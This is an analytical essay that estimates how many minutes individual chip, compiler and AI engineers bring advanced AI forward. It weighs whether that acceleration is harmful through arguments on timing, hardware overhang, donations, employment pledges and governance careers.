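Hardly any engineer has an effect close to the average, because a few projects account for most of the total. FlashAttention, which had only a handful of inventors, made training about 15% faster than a previous record that was already well tuned. If every frontier developer gained 15%, AI would reach any given level 15 to 22 days sooner, until someone else would have found the same improvement. An average engineer's year of work brings AI forward by 7.4 minutes, so this gain equals 2,900 to 4,300 such years.

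Estimates for open-source software suggest a similar imbalance, with 5% of developers creating 96% of the value. If this held for AI systems engineers, they would still bring AI forward by an average of 7.4 minutes each, before accounting for replacement, but each person in the top 5% would contribute nearly two and a half hours and everybody else about 19 seconds. The imbalance may be smaller, since large companies divide important projects among many people.

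*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* describes the quality of software projects with a power law. If the lowest quality is 1, the fraction of projects above quality *q* is *q*^−γ. When γ is smaller, exceptional projects are more common and account for more of the total quality. If engineers' effects follow the same pattern, the gap between the mean and median effect depends on γ.

| γ | Share of the total from the top 1% | Mean divided by median |
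|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1.9 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 5.9 |
| 1.05 | 80% | 11 |

A γ only slightly above 1 therefore makes the average several times the typical result. It also makes the average hard to measure, because a survey of a hundred engineers would probably miss the few with the largest effects.

Wide use doesn't guarantee a large counterfactual effect either. OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists a November 2026 article called "Scaling Git at OpenAI", so at least one frontier company depends on Git enough to have engineers working on it. But without Git, AI developers could have used Mercurial and would probably have lost little. FlashAttention has fewer users than Git but may have advanced AI more.

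An engineer who has no idea how a project will turn out can still use the average, because it already includes the small chance of a very large effect. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making an improvement as large as FlashAttention is worth 2 to 3 minutes. But engineers usually know something about their chances. Somebody redesigning an operation that every language model uses has a much better chance of a large effect than somebody maintaining a driver for old network cards, who should use a figure far below the average.

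### When agents do the engineering

AI agents make the headcount harder to define. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

Running time doesn't measure useful work, so an agent's day may be worth less than a person's. If it is worth a fraction *a* of a human day, then

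effective number of workers = number of people × (1 + 3.1*a*)

With an *a* of 0.2, 10,000 engineers and their agents do the work of 16,200 people, and an engineer who uses no agents brings AI forward by 4.5 minutes instead of 7.4. With an *a* of 1, they do the work of 41,000 people, and the engineer without agents brings AI forward by 1.8 minutes.

An engineer who directs a typical number of agents could count the full 7.4 minutes if those agents would otherwise have done nothing. But the company would probably let a colleague use the same computing budget, so the engineer should count only the extra value of directing the agents well. That value may still be large, because at OpenAI over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

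Agents may also make engineers' effects more unequal. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that a few people seem comfortable running many agents while most use them more hesitantly. But researchers who use more computing don't necessarily achieve more. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing supply had also grown.

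Some engineers will become easier to replace sooner than others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will succeed about half the time at some software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years, and nine times out of ten at tasks that would take hours or days. The prediction covers only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. Much GPU-kernel work fits this description, because a program can measure a kernel's speed and compare its output with the correct answer. Engineers who trace faults that appear only on thousands of machines have no such quick test, so agents should take over their work more slowly.

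For people who build general tools, agents can have the opposite effect, because agents run compilers and Git too. If AI companies make up 5% of a tool's use and their agents raise that use 4.1-fold, their share rises to 18%, assuming nobody else's use grows. Other programmers also run agents, so the real increase in share is probably smaller.

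## Whether speeding up AI is harmful, and what follows for engineers

An AI systems engineer who brings AI forward by 2.5 minutes a year may be doing a little good or a little harm. If AI arrives sooner, its benefits do too, but people have less time to make it safe. We can't tell which matters more from the size of the engineer's effect, because a larger effect increases both the gain and the loss.

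In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or 118 a minute. If advanced AI soon prevented nearly all deaths, getting it 2.5 minutes earlier would save about 295 people. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. Losing 2.5 minutes of preparation would then cause an average of 390 deaths among the world's 8.2 billion people. If a year of preparation lowered the chance by only half a point, the average would be 195 deaths, and the engineer would do more good than harm.

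Speeding up AI breaks even if a year of preparation would lower the risk of disaster by about three-quarters of a percentage point, whether an engineer speeds AI up by a second or an hour. The break-even point is somewhat lower after allowing for the chance that AI goes badly, since reaching a disaster sooner saves nobody. It is far lower for anyone who counts future generations, because they would never live if humanity went extinct. Nobody has measured how much a year of preparation lowers the risk, and much of the dispute is about that number.

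### Whether safety work can keep up

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, argued on LessWrong that slower economic growth might be good news. He expected safe AI to depend on a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so adding people would help only a little. He thought unsafe AI could come from many people cobbling together separate pieces, and from brute computing power. Faster growth supplies more people and computing power, so it would favour unsafe AI.

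Suppose safety research takes 25 years however many people work on it, because each discovery depends on the one before, while powerful AI takes 30,000 person-years of work that researchers can divide freely. With 1,000 AI researchers, powerful AI takes 30 years, and the safety research is finished five years before it arrives. With 1,500, powerful AI takes only 20 years and arrives five years before the safety research is finished.

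Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should avoid opportunities to speed up the economy, which is much like the question tool engineers ask about AI. He wasn't proposing to slow the economy, because one person's effect on it would be tiny.

Critics replied that chip research already had plenty of money and safety research had very little, so a richer world might help safety more. Others feared that stagnation would make societies more hostile. For instance, a new cold war could slow the economy while speeding up military AI.

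Yudkowsky's argument applies better to AI chips than to growth in general, since chips supply computing power directly. But the argument depends on safety research consisting mostly of insights that must come one after another. Much of that research now consists of experiments on existing models, which many people can run at once, so the gap is probably smaller than it looked in 2013.

### Dangers and defences that arrive together

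The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in "On Progress and Prosperity" that general progress has little effect on the very long run. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but the same events would have followed a hundred years sooner. Growth must eventually level off, so distant descendants will be about equally rich either way. Most threats to civilisation, such as nuclear war, come from technology, so faster progress brings them forward at almost the same rate as the defences against them.

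Asteroids and volcanoes are an exception because their timing doesn't depend on technology. Christiano put the combined yearly risk from natural disasters and hostile aliens at less than 0.01%. Moving all progress forward by a year therefore avoids less than 0.01 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the benefit of an extra year if it would have made AI even slightly safer.

Christiano thought faster AI would greatly benefit people alive today. For the long run, though, he thought that which kinds of knowledge advance first matters about ten times more than how fast AI advances. By this reasoning, a faster version of Git hardly matters, because it helps nearly everyone who writes software, including safety researchers. A chip that helps AI companies far more than safety researchers could matter, though one engineer's share of the effect would still be small.

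Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, gives Bostrom's example of brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software. If emulations came first, they might help people control the AI that followed. But the world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, and research on emulation could accidentally produce brain-like AI, so even in this example it is hard to say which order is better.

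Bostrom was more confident about hardware, and thought faster progress in it was probably bad because it brings AI sooner, lets developers succeed by brute force with less understanding, and allows small, careless projects to compete. Better computers had also helped people communicate and think about AI risk, but Bostrom thought existing ones were already good enough for that. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same summary, replied that people in the 1800s could have said they had enough machines, and would have been wrong.

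Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) applies the idea to everyday choices. It would nudge a student slightly from electrical engineering towards physics with philosophy, in the hope that wisdom will keep pace with technology. The nudge is only slight, and a student with a gift for engineering may have much stronger reasons to choose engineering.

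### The cost of waiting

Yudkowsky and Christiano were mainly concerned with the long run. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now and reaches a very different conclusion. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, because medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, then launching gives a longer average life when

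(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, the best delay is often between a few months and several years. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very quickly. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Safety researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could then study the real system.

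These models probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. They use an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population per year. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but that makes little difference for a delay of a year or two.

Chip and compiler engineers mostly affect how soon advanced AI arrives. They can't ensure that anyone pauses at that point, and Bostrom's case for speed is weaker without the pause. He also thinks that a small change in the length of the pause would matter more than an equal change in the arrival date.

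The mathematician Haggstrom calls the acceleration that Bostrom favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's models, older people should generally want AI sooner because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries instead about AI killing him before he reaches 65.

### The overhang argument

Some people think that going faster now could make AI safer later by avoiding a hardware overhang, a stock of chips much larger than the first advanced AI needs. If chips keep improving while AI research lags, the crucial discovery could suddenly let developers run a huge number of powerful systems. If price-performance kept growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, a ten-year delay would let developers run 54 times as many copies on the first day for the same money. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) describes a talk with Carl Shulman, who joined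 Sandberg in arguing that an early arrival of advanced AI would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects this argument. Even an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power to run might discover new algorithms and chip designs that could soon lead to a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. A company that trains a model on an enormous cluster can use the same cluster to run many copies once training ends. Yudkowsky and Soares add that OpenAI's Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more hardware. His actions undermine his use of the argument but don't show that the argument is wrong.

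The forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects more generally that developers can only close an overhang by discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. For a few years, the technique was known mainly to a small circle of people who used the text game AI Dungeon. When it became widely known, companies trained their models to use it, which made the models much more capable.

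The post also warns, with a graph, that small early gains compound. A critic replied that the "small" gain on the graph equalled a third to a half of the time left before disaster. If progress is exponential, a gain that puts developers a week ahead today still leaves them a week ahead in ten years. Their lead in capability is larger by then, but they also cover that distance faster. The critic is right, and the same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

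The post's stronger argument is that closing an overhang leaves less time to prepare. Another participant suggested that closing one is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway, and if closing it early doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. If an engineer could press a button that delivered half of the remaining research at once and then stopped all AI research until the world would have reached that point anyway, people would have longer to study capable models without bringing the final date any closer. But engineers can't impose such a pause, and a company that sees an impressive new result is more likely to invest more than to stop.

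### Opposite verdicts on chips and software

The overhang argument can reverse the usual ranking of jobs. In the LessWrong thread, lc considered frontier research the worst work and chips for machine learning less bad. But chip engineers add to the stock of hardware, while researchers who find better AI methods put that stock to use before it grows. Someone worried only about a sudden jump in AI capabilities should therefore prefer the researchers' work.

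Compilers and GPU kernels are harder to judge. If advanced AI is held back by a missing idea, a faster compiler has the same effect as more chips, because it lets developers run more copies of the AI once someone finds the idea. If it is held back by a lack of effective compute instead, compiler engineers use up improvements that AI systems could otherwise make very quickly later. Suppose software could eventually become 1,000 times as efficient. If people have already achieved a tenfold gain when AI takes over the research, a further 100-fold gain remains, compared with only 50-fold if they have achieved a 20-fold gain.

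*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* takes the second view. In this model, a rapid takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so developers with more hardware reach it with less efficient software. That leaves a larger software overhang, which AI can use up faster than anyone can build chip factories.

| What AI is waiting for | Better chips | Better compilers and GPU kernels | Better AI methods |
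|---|---|---|---|
| A missing idea | Larger jump | Larger jump | Smaller jump |
| Enough effective compute | Larger jump | Smaller jump | Smaller jump |

The table leaves out when the jump happens. Better AI methods make the jump smaller but also make it happen sooner, and better compilers do the same in the second row. The argument would justify such work only if a smaller jump were worth more than the lost preparation time, and nobody has shown that it is. AI companies now buy chips as fast as factories can make them, so there is little idle hardware for new methods to use up.

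A pause in AI training could change these verdicts. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once training resumed. Both chip and software engineers would then be adding to the overhang.

### Avoiding the work or giving money

The LessWrong commenter who advised people to avoid working on anything AI needs compared AI research to joining Napoleon's army. But the commenter didn't want compiler engineers to ruin their careers. They thought someone who has spent three years learning the work, still enjoys it and can't earn as much elsewhere should continue, because money gives people who worry about AI more influence.

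Another user called this a cop-out because money helps only if people spend it on the problem. They suggested donating to AI safety, and thought even 1% of income would probably outweigh the harm from something as indirect as compiler work.

We can test this by estimating how much safety work the world loses when AI arrives sooner. Suppose the engineer earns $150,000 and gives away $1,500 a year, and a donated dollar does as much good as the average dollar that safety organisations spend. If the world spends $1 billion a year on safety, seven seconds of that work costs about $220, so the general compiler engineer's donation more than offsets the loss. The table gives the level of world spending at which the donation would just offset the loss, using the earlier estimates that count a third of each person's work as additional.

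| Job | Time brought forward per year | World safety spending at which 1% breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| General compiler engineer | 7 seconds | $6.8 billion a year |
| AI systems engineer | 2.5 minutes | $315 million a year |
| Frontier researcher | 9 minutes | $88 million a year |

The 1% claim is therefore plausible for general compiler engineers, but doubtful for people who work only on AI. It also depends on money being able to replace time. If Yudkowsky is right that safety depends on a chain of insights, a donation can't fully make up for losing even seven seconds.

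An engineer can follow the donation advice alone, but the advice to avoid all such work makes sense mainly as a rule for many people, since a single compiler engineer who quits delays AI by seconds. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues for such a rule because small contributions add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. But if all compiler engineers followed it, hospitals, banks and safety researchers would lose the engineers' work too. A rule that covered only frontier research and specialised AI tools would achieve much of the same delay with far less harm to other users of compilers.

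### Learning AI skills at an AI company

Logan Zoellner advises people to join whichever company will teach them the most machine learning, arguing in part that somebody else would otherwise take the job. Zoellner also expects a small group of thoughtful people to solve AI safety, and believes that greater skill improves one's chances of joining them. If their company does something reckless, Zoellner says, employees should resist by complaining, leaking information or even chaining themselves to a server.

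For one person, this could be a good bet. By the earlier estimate, five years of frontier research bring AI forward by about 44 minutes. Suppose 2,000 people work on AI safety and a newcomer adds as much as the average member. A year of the newcomer's work then equals 263 minutes of the whole field's progress, or 88 minutes if only a third of that work would not have happened otherwise. At the lower figure, about six months of safety work would offset the five years of frontier research.

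The weak point in Zoellner's advice is that the person may never switch. The Napoleon commenter spent years seeing doctors whose advice they knew was bad, and tended to follow it anyway. They doubted that people could resist an employer's views any better. They also argued that skill in making models more capable is of little use for some safety research, such as the more mathematical kind. The advice is therefore better suited to someone with a definite plan to switch than to someone who only hopes to.

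Working on safety inside an AI company avoids the need to switch. A former member of OpenAI's alignment team, which tried to make models follow human intentions, defended the team's published research as reducing risk. But the Napoleon commenter worried that a safety team could make a company's researchers and managers less careful, just as guardrails can encourage drivers to take more risks.

### A shared pledge

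Another participant wanted to replace the feeling that some jobs are "icky" with a strategy, and suggested that engineers could sign an "adequacy pledge" to work only for organisations that meet six safety standards based on Yudkowsky's guidelines. If no organisation met all six, a weaker version would let people join the best one available. Companies could then see how many skilled people they lose by being careless.

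The effect depends almost entirely on how many people sign. One frontier researcher who signs and refuses a job delays AI by about nine minutes a year. If 1,000 of the 5,000 frontier researchers assumed earlier signed, they would delay it by about six days a year, or by up to 18 if companies couldn't replace any of them. A company might also improve its safety practices to avoid losing so many people, which could matter more than the delay. However, a company that refused to change would be left with the staff who care least about safety.

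A pledge about employers would have less effect on public tools, because any AI company can use GCC or Triton, including one that its contributors have promised never to join. To have the same influence, tool engineers would need to control who can use their work, and they give up that control when they release code under an open-source licence.

### Using chip expertise in AI governance

80,000 Hours recommends that people with hardware skills help govern AI instead. Its review *AI hardware* argues that governments can regulate AI through its chips, because developers need them, officials can count them, and only a few companies make them. Chip experts can forecast AI progress, help design ways to monitor large training runs, and work out whether security features built into chips would be useful. They can also advise policymakers while keeping an industry job.

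In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours knew of only about 13 to 32 people doing this kind of forecasting or governance work full-time with a focus on extinction-level risks. One more person would have enlarged the field by 3–8%, whereas an AI systems engineer is one of perhaps 10,000. The field has probably grown since, but even if it were ten times as large, a newcomer would make up a much larger share of it than of AI engineering. The advice can therefore be useful even if few people follow it, although the work achieves little if governments ignore it.

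Governance work can also do harm. Limits on who may buy chips can increase international tension or concentrate power, and monitoring can invade privacy. People also usually need several years of study or industry work to gain the expertise for governance, and may speed up AI in the meantime. Three years of work as an AI systems engineer bring AI forward by about seven and a half minutes, which does little harm if the engineer then moves into governance. High industry salaries make that move harder, so 80,000 Hours suggests saving more than usual while working in industry.
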